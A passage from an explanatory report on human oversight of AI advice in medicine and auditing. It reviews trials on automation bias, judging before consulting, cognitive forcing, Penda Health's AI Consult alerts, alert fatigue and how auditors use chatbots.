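
Several of the differences behind the table are small enough to be due to chance, so it can show the general pattern but can't be used as a forecast. It does suggest that judging first helps less in everyday use than in experiments where a third or half of the advice is wrong. With a tool that errs in one case in ten, whether the reviewer judges or asks first would change few decisions on average. The order would matter more in the kinds of case where the tool is known to be weak, or where nobody will check the decision again.

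The medical studies have reached different conclusions about which order is better. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* favours judging first, the chatbot trial and the GP trial lean towards asking first, and the radiology study found little difference in accuracy. The studies also tested different kinds of AI help. A list of possibilities is most useful before the reviewer has finished gathering facts, whereas the AI's verdict is safer after she has committed to an answer and a reason.

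A GP can ask the tool what to consider before she makes her judgment, and ask for its estimate afterwards. At the start of the appointment, she could ask which conditions and warning signs to consider in a 58-year-old man with five weeks of loose stools. After examining him, she would write down her estimate of his cancer risk and her reason for it. She would then ask for the tool's estimate in a new conversation, giving it the findings but not her conclusion. None of these studies tested this sequence. It also takes two queries instead of one, so it makes more sense before a decision not to refer than before a routine prescription.

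## Does freedom to ignore the tool protect reviewers from wrong advice?

A reviewer can ignore an AI tool by leaving its advice unread or by reading the advice and rejecting it. She usually can't tell whether advice is wrong before she reads it, so if she leaves some unread, she misses good advice as well as bad. To avoid only the bad advice, she has to read it and recognise that it is wrong.

Between June and August 2025, the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained doctors can do this. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use ordinary references and choose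 whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

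| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the harm from each error, because they include three vignettes for which both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the altered cases, a loss of 29 percentage points. If the roughly 30% of physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT did no worse, the loss among those who did was about 40 points. So the physicians didn't copy every error, but neither their training nor their freedom to ignore ChatGPT was enough to protect them.

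In the Pakistani trial, the comparison group received error-free advice from ChatGPT, so the 14-point drop is the difference between good and bad advice. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the abstract of a talk, instead describes it as a drop relative to unassisted physicians. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy well below its level without AI. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it.

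Physicians should see a much lower error rate than one in two in ordinary use. If a tool erred in one case in ten and accuracy fell by 29 points in those cases, physicians would make about three fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients than with a tool that never erred. But they might be worse at resisting each error when errors are rare, since three bad recommendations out of six give an attentive reader some reason for suspicion. The six cases were also written, so the physicians could not re-examine a patient.

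A mammography experiment introduced errors after a run of good advice, which is closer to how they occur in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%.

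### Three causes of a wrong final answer

Suppose the chatbot tells the GP that her 58-year-old patient has irritable bowel syndrome and doesn't need an urgent referral. She might not notice that the answer takes no account of his father's cancer. She might notice, but defer to the chatbot because she assumes it is more accurate about the guidelines than she is. Or she might feel uneasy about the answer without knowing enough about referral criteria to check it. She would make the same decision in all three cases, but a reminder to slow down would mainly help in the first.

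Advice can make errors harder to notice by lowering the amount of evidence a person requires. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 British adults judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time. The researchers separated two quantities:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

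H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells real themes from false ones. The criterion measures how much evidence they want before accepting a theme.

Recommendations did not significantly change sensitivity or overall accuracy, but they lowered the criterion by 0.19, and by 0.34 when an explanation came with them. For example, a person with a sensitivity of 1 and the study's baseline criterion of 1.16 would accept about a quarter of the real themes and 5% of the false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise those rates to 37% and 9%. Participants with more relevant knowledge were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no higher than other participants'. The participants were lay people solving word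 puzzles, so the size of the shift may differ for professionals.

Deferring to a tool is easier to observe when people write down their own answer first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that uses the model Llama 4 Scout and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer before giving a final answer.

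The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. They can't have missed the conflict, because it was in front of them. In 15 of the 17, they had judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer. A cited passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the claim it is cited for. Some of these physicians may have guessed correctly at first, and so had little reason to keep their answer.

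Lack of knowledge is the hardest cause to fix during a review. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and people defer more as the output becomes harder to verify. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The GP can look up a referral rule in a minute if the chatbot names it, but checking a long account of why the symptoms suggest an irritable bowel may take as long as assessing the patient.

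### Telling the reviewer when to trust the tool

Better information about the tool's reliability might protect physicians from its wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a follow-up trial with ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians evaluate six vignettes with the model's recommendations, and one group also receives a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah, the nudge consists of "baseline accuracy anchoring" and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

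Guo and colleagues distinguish between following the model too often or too rarely and following it on the wrong occasions. The accuracy figure addresses the first failing, and the coloured signal addresses the second. The signal can help only if it tracks the model's errors. In the jaw-disease experiment by Geduk and colleagues, chatbots that had been given a specialist's wrong diagnosis were about as confident when wrong as when right. A green label based on that confidence would have made some of the wrong answers look safe.

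A nudge can also reduce over-reliance by leading physicians to consult the model less, in which case they will accept fewer errors but also miss correct suggestions. If it instead leads them to read each recommendation more critically, they may reject the errors and keep most of the good advice. To tell these responses apart, researchers have to compare how often each group consults the model.

### The form of the explanation

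The layout of an answer can also affect how well a reviewer judges it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

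| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, agreement depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would produce.

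Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. In their figures, radiologists who saw the reasoning resisted wrong diagnoses better than those who saw a ranked list, but no better than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the reasoning group's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

To allow for that, the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the bare diagnosis and 78% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and radiologists still did better with the reasoning in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right. There is therefore stronger evidence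 that step-by-step output improves diagnosis than that it helps people catch mistakes.

The ranked list did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so the reader stops thinking of others. By contrast, the early list that helped GPs in another trial did not favour any one diagnosis. Some radiologists would probably have made the same mistakes without GPT-4's list.

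### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds a step at the moment of decision to make people think when they might otherwise accept an answer on trust. Medicine used the idea before it was applied to AI, in checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

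The researchers tested three forcing steps. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison groups saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. The button design is voluntary consultation, so the physicians in Pakistan already had a mild form of cognitive forcing.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the comparison groups followed it 64% of the time, while those with a forcing step followed it 48% of the time. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, over-reliance was 30% without a forcing step and 26% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

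Forcing steps only partly offset the harm from wrong advice. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion immediately and 27% for those with a forcing step. The steps therefore recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to wrong advice. They could do little for the half of participants who would have been wrong without the AI.

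Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had likewise found that, on the full task, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy such thinking.

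Forcing physicians to make their own assessment also didn't improve their oversight of a faulty diagnostic system in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, and it took longer. The paper suggests that physicians may struggle to detect malfunctions at all, and that hospitals and developers may be better placed to find them by monitoring the system across many patients. If a tool consistently underestimates one group's risk, its answer for each patient may still be plausible, so a doctor who sees one patient at a time could think hard about every answer without spotting the pattern.

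Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer AI output. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered a changed step, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of an accurate review were less than half those of the group with no exercise. This makes the assumptions exercise hard to recommend, although Ghosh and colleagues favour it. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but this did not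 significantly reduce over-reliance either.

### The cost of resisting advice

A measure that makes people more sceptical can also lead them to reject good advice. In the meal experiment, a forcing step improved answers when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy in finding the ingredient was 57% with the step and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people answered correctly about 67% of the time with the step and 72% without it.

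As with judging first, whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool errs. Forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the advice is right, so it breaks even when about 21% of the advice is wrong. At an error rate of 10%, it would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 points. The 5-point loss is only an estimate from rounded averages, and the break-even point could be quite different for another task. A reviewer might also accept a small overall loss if the errors she avoids are much more serious than the ones she adds, such as missed cancers rather than unnecessary tests.

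The physicians who used CORA made a similar trade-off, depending on what they thought of its citations. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician's first answer or only CORA's answer was right.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

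When physicians found no supporting citation, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice but also two thirds of the right advice. They were correct in 40 of those 75 decisions, and would have been correct in 50 if they had always followed CORA. The lack of a supporting citation was a good reason to investigate an answer rather than reject it outright.

The 92% and 35% are based on small numbers. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so a physician who was inclined to accept CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously. The participants had no other references to consult, whereas a GP who finds that a citation doesn't support the chatbot's advice can open the referral guideline or ring a colleague, and may discover that the advice was right.

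## What changes when the tool speaks without being asked?

Unprompted advice can catch errors that professionals miss because they feel too confident to ask, and it does not require them to query the tool in every case. For example, software that reads a GP's notes as she types could warn her about bowel cancer even if she feels sure that her patient has irritable bowel syndrome. But the software's designers then decide when to interrupt her, and she has to work out what it means when no warning appears.

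The largest studies of unprompted advice come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then practise under supervision for a year. In February 2024, Penda gave its clinicians an AI tool that offered advice only when asked. The clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a topic and received feedback from a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically.

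### How AI Consult works

The automatic version, AI Consult, runs a check whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends everything recorded so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines, details about Penda's clinics and examples of how to grade problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, in under three seconds on average.

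Green appears as a tick, and the clinician carries on. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she can continue. She can then keep her entry or change it, and AI Consult checks any new version.

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Running the checks earlier still lets her judge first, because AI Consult comments on a diagnosis only after she has entered one. Some AI code reviews, by contrast, arrive before the human reviewer has started. AI Consult's comment isn't fully independent, though, since GPT-4o can see what the clinician wrote.

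### Errors and alerts in 15 clinics

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the rest, the software ran in the background and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

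| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction with AI Consult, main period (from 1 March) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, in the main period, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

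The main reason for caution is that the graders saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), and a grader can't tell whether a clinician never asked a question or just didn't write down the answer. Pairs of graders also agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a visit contained an error, although such disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

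At first, the red alerts changed little. In 35% to 40% of visits, at least one was unresolved at the end, about the same share as for clinicians who never saw the alerts. Some alerts arrived late because the software slowed down when many people used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines.

Penda sped up the software during the first month and then began encouraging clinicians to use it. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained its strengths and limits, coaches followed up with individuals, and each clinician received her rate of unresolved red alerts and her ranking among her peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

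Korom and colleagues attribute much of the larger reduction in errors after February to the encouragement. It probably helped, but Penda didn't randomly assign it, and it coincided with faster software, better prompts and growing familiarity. The plausible ranges for the two periods also overlap. And a clinician whose employer ranks her on unresolved alerts has a reason to edit the record until the pop-ups stop, whether or not she treats the patient differently.

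Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for clinicians without it stayed between 45% and 50%. Better record-keeping may explain part of the drop, since missing vital signs were enough to trigger a red alert. But first alerts about treatment also fell, by 10 to 15 percentage points, which suggests that clinicians had learned something about prescribing too. Among the tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, however, the rate was rising again by the end.

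### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Fewer errors in the notes should eventually lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) tested this at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

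Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Before adjustment, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were therefore about 8% higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). In the main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

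Raw and adjusted figures can disagree when the two groups attend different clinics. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both clinics:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where few treatments fail | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Clinic B, where more treatments fail | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 75 of 2,000 (3.75%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 90 of 4,000 (2.25%) |

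The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because more of its patients attended Clinic B. Adjustment compares patients within the same clinic, which removes that distortion.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their own results, but the same thing probably happened. They randomised clinicians instead of patients, and the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI Consult and 90 with it, while another contributed 401 without it and 1,088 with it. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, which makes the estimates look more consistent than they are. The adjusted result is the better guide, and it is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

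The decisions seemed to improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it.

Better decisions may not improve outcomes within 14 days, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. The earlier study implies that AI Consult prevents about 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about 3 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was large enough to detect a fall of 10 per 1,000. Its estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the result can't distinguish a benefit of that size from none.

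Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure, also take longer than two weeks to appear. Others may never appear in a measure that depends on whether patients come back. In the study by Korom and colleagues, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). A patient who expected an antibiotic and rightly didn't get one may try another clinic.

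The trial also gave clinicians no special encouragement to follow the alerts. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the physicians considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4%. Under-reliance on the AI's advice seems to have been a bigger problem here than over-reliance, which is the usual worry. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the alerts, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

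### A copilot that listens to the consultation

AI Consult can comment only on what the clinician has typed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tests an assistant that listens to the conversation and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with suggested questions and examinations. The assistant used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. In April and May 2025, 13 Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomized which consultations had the assistant. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

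The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points (plausible range 2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis listed was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant. The doctors without it could not look anything up, so the trial doesn't show whether the assistant is better than an ordinary reference.

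The assistant also ran in the background of the other consultations, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. This makes it possible to separate the assistant's influence from agreement that would have occurred anyway. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched a leading suggestion. The top row is calculated from the published counts.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor saw it | Doctor did not see it |
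|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who didn't see it. Seeing the suggestion could explain only the 17-point difference, and even that could be chance. Seeing a correct suggestion raised agreement by about the same amount. The doctors therefore showed little sign of telling good suggestions from bad ones, and they gained because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

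The assistant seemed to raise accuracy most on the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and to lower it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. Both figures are probably exaggerated. The researchers ranked cases by how well unassisted doctors did on them, but each case had only about three unassisted attempts. A case that those doctors happened to get right would count as easy, and the assisted doctors would tend to look worse on it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis. If it holds, an assistant that comments on every case would do some harm on the cases where doctors least need it.

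### Drawing attention or recommending an answer

An alert can point to a problem without proposing a solution. The GP's software could display "bowel cancer: refer urgently", or it could highlight the patient's age and new symptoms and leave her to decide what they mean.

*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the researchers who ran the experiment, describes a test of both approaches with about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked these moments as important but didn't recommend a move. In the rest, players had no help.

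Players chose better moves at the critical moments when the AI recommended one, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer over their moves. The attention signal improved the immediate move less, but it also improved the moves that followed. Both kinds of signal were better than no help. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from the attention signal alone, while weaker players got less out of it. The article gives no figures for the decline after a recommended move, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit players lost.

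The researchers think players stopped concentrating, and one participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the recommended moves. Another explanation is that the best move leads to positions the player can't handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), also a chess study, points out that recommending the optimal move assumes optimal play afterwards, which a person may not manage. A GP could have the same difficulty if software recommended a drug that needs monitoring she has never done. She might treat the patient better with the second-best drug.

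*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) studied AI support for diverting flights by putting 32 professional pilots through three simulated emergencies. Eight pilots had a system that recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another eight had continuous support, which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight so that they could prepare a plan before anything went wrong, but made no recommendations. A third group of eight had continuous support followed by recommendations, and the last eight had the same airport data without AI.

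In one emergency, a power cut closed the destination, Hamburg. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but didn't account for the other flights that would also divert there.

| Version of the system | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |

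Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. The highlights could also mislead pilots. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe.

Recommendations didn't save time compared with continuous support. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster than those without AI. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the difference could be due to chance. Many of the pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca as the place to go in an urgent case, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it from scratch. In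 *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, the thesis that includes this study, Zhang (2024) concludes that recommendations can help but should come towards the end of the decision.

### Alert fatigue

People who see too many unimportant alerts begin to dismiss the important ones too. Because of this alert fatigue, a more sensitive tool can prevent fewer errors. Suppose that 1,000 visits contain 50 serious errors. A sensitive setting catches 40 of them and raises 190 false alarms, while a strict setting catches 30 and raises 19. If clinicians acted on every correct alert, the sensitive setting would prevent more errors. But if the false alarms led them to act on only half of the correct alerts, compared with nine in ten under the strict setting, the sensitive setting would prevent 20 errors and the strict one 27.

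Penda ran into this problem during testing. Early versions displayed a red alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing. These requests for more information were reasonable, but clinicians could not have met them all without changing how they took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule. Another fault created a loop in which acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check on a half-written note, which could produce another red alert. The yellow bell was a compromise that let clinicians see less serious problems without being interrupted.

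AI Consult returned an average of about seven and a half responses per visit. Most didn't interrupt anyone, but nearly half of visits triggered a red alert at the start of the study. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue in the survey at the end, and one described getting red alerts about injections even after recording that the patient couldn't keep any medicine down. The share of unresolved alerts fell during the study, whereas fatigue would be expected to raise it. However, the study lasted only 11 weeks and included constant coaching, so it doesn't show how clinicians would respond after a year of alerts.

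### Reading silence as approval

If the GP never consults a chatbot, she knows that she has no second opinion, but when a tool gives advice unprompted, the absence of a warning can look like a second opinion. Some of the pilots who had already chosen an airport felt reassured when the system highlighted nothing there. The researchers had told all the pilots that the system ignored any factor not shown in its table, yet six of the eight who received recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover.

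At Penda, the graders found many errors in visits that ended with a green tick:

| Final colour | Error in history | Error in tests | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A green tick meant a lower risk of error, except for tests, where the colour made no difference. But graders still judged that one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans with a green tick contained an error.

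The software could not have caught some of these errors, because it has only what the clinician has recorded. If the GP doesn't ask about family history, or doesn't record the answer, a green tick may appear beside "irritable bowel syndrome" in the record of a man whose father had bowel cancer. In other cases the software had the information it needed. Penda's safety reports include the case of a patient in early pregnancy who received an unsuitable medicine without AI Consult suggesting a safer one.

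Penda added the tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The tick shows that the check has finished, but a busy clinician could easily take it to mean that her decision is right. A more informative message might list what the software had checked and what was missing, such as "no drug interactions found; family history not recorded". None of these studies tested such a message, and it would give clinicians more to skim.

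A clinic can also check how often visits with no alert contain errors by having a second clinician review a random sample of them. Penda's graders read the visits marked with green ticks too, so they could count errors that a review of red alerts alone would have missed.

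## How do auditors consult AI, and what happens to their judgement?

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated. Much of her information comes from the managers who prepared the accounts, and they may want her to accept a particular figure, whereas a GP's patient usually wants the right diagnosis. She therefore has to test the managers' figures against other evidence, document that evidence, and keep a questioning attitude towards it, known as professional scepticism.

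*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) illustrates the auditor's task with a fictional manufacturer. The company has recorded an allowance of $850,000 for customers who may not pay. The audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million, so the company may have overstated its profit by about $1.1 million. Under the auditing standards that Wang summarises, the auditor asks management to explain the gap and then looks for evidence that supports or contradicts the explanation. The explanation alone is not enough, even in writing. If the finance director says customers now pay faster, the auditor might check how much they have paid since the year end.

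A chatbot can suggest which records to test, but its assessment that management's explanation sounds plausible isn't evidence that any customer has paid. Researchers can't easily score the auditor's decision either, because nobody knows at the time of the audit which customers will pay. Experiments on estimates therefore often have no correct answer to compare against, and instead measure how far auditors would adjust management's figure.

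### What auditors use chatbots for

No published study appears to have analysed a log of auditors' AI queries. The evidence on what auditors ask comes from surveys and interviews, which are less precise than the query logs of security analysts and doctors.

Many auditors now use AI. *Deloitte triples number of auditors using AI chatbot* (Financial News) reports that the share of Deloitte's UK audit staff using the firm's own chatbot tripled in a year to nearly 75%. *Audit teams' AI use common but most lack strategy* (Santhebennur, 2026) describes a 2026 poll of 743 audit professionals in which 93% reported some use of AI.

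Auditors may use AI much less for testing evidence than overall adoption figures suggest. *On the Frontlines* (Ostojic, 2025) cites a survey in which 41% of audit teams used generative AI, but only 13% used it in planning, 11% in reporting and 6% in fieldwork, when auditors gather and test evidence. Ostojic was writing about internal auditors, who review their own employer, so the figures may differ for the outside firms that audit published accounts.

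In a year-long study at Beever and Struthers, a mid-sized UK accounting firm, researchers surveyed more than 200 accounting professionals, who may not all have been auditors, and held 50 interviews. *AI cannot replace human judgement in accounting, ICAS study shows*, an article from Alliance Manchester Business School, reports that 53% used generative AI to write emails and edit text, 46% to summarise meetings or documents, and 33% for spreadsheets and similar work. A count of their queries would therefore include a lot of editing, as with the security analysts.

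Some of the accountants also used AI as a "sparring partner", to organise information and explore other lines of reasoning. *Generative AI and Professional Judgement*, by Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, reports preliminary findings from a mid-sized UK practice where staff did this for well-defined, less risky tasks and left complex, risky ones to people. The German GP trainees, by contrast, consulted AI most often about ambiguous cases. Keeping AI out of the hardest judgements protects them from its errors, but also rules out a second view from it where one might help most.

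*Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, gives a similar picture. Auditors were using chatbots to research clients and their businesses, but its author thought the case for using them to identify risks of material misstatement (errors big enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts) had not yet been made.

Researchers have published many prompts that auditors could use. Noma (2025), in *Study on the Potential Utilization of Generative AI in Audit Practices*, a paper for Japan's financial regulator, describes a six-step method. The auditor specifies the task, the action, the input data and the output, gives examples, and then supplies the data. With these prompts, GPT-4 could detect anomalies in journal entries, the records that make up a company's books. But these prompts are researchers' proposals, and an auditor in a hurry may type only a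 single line.

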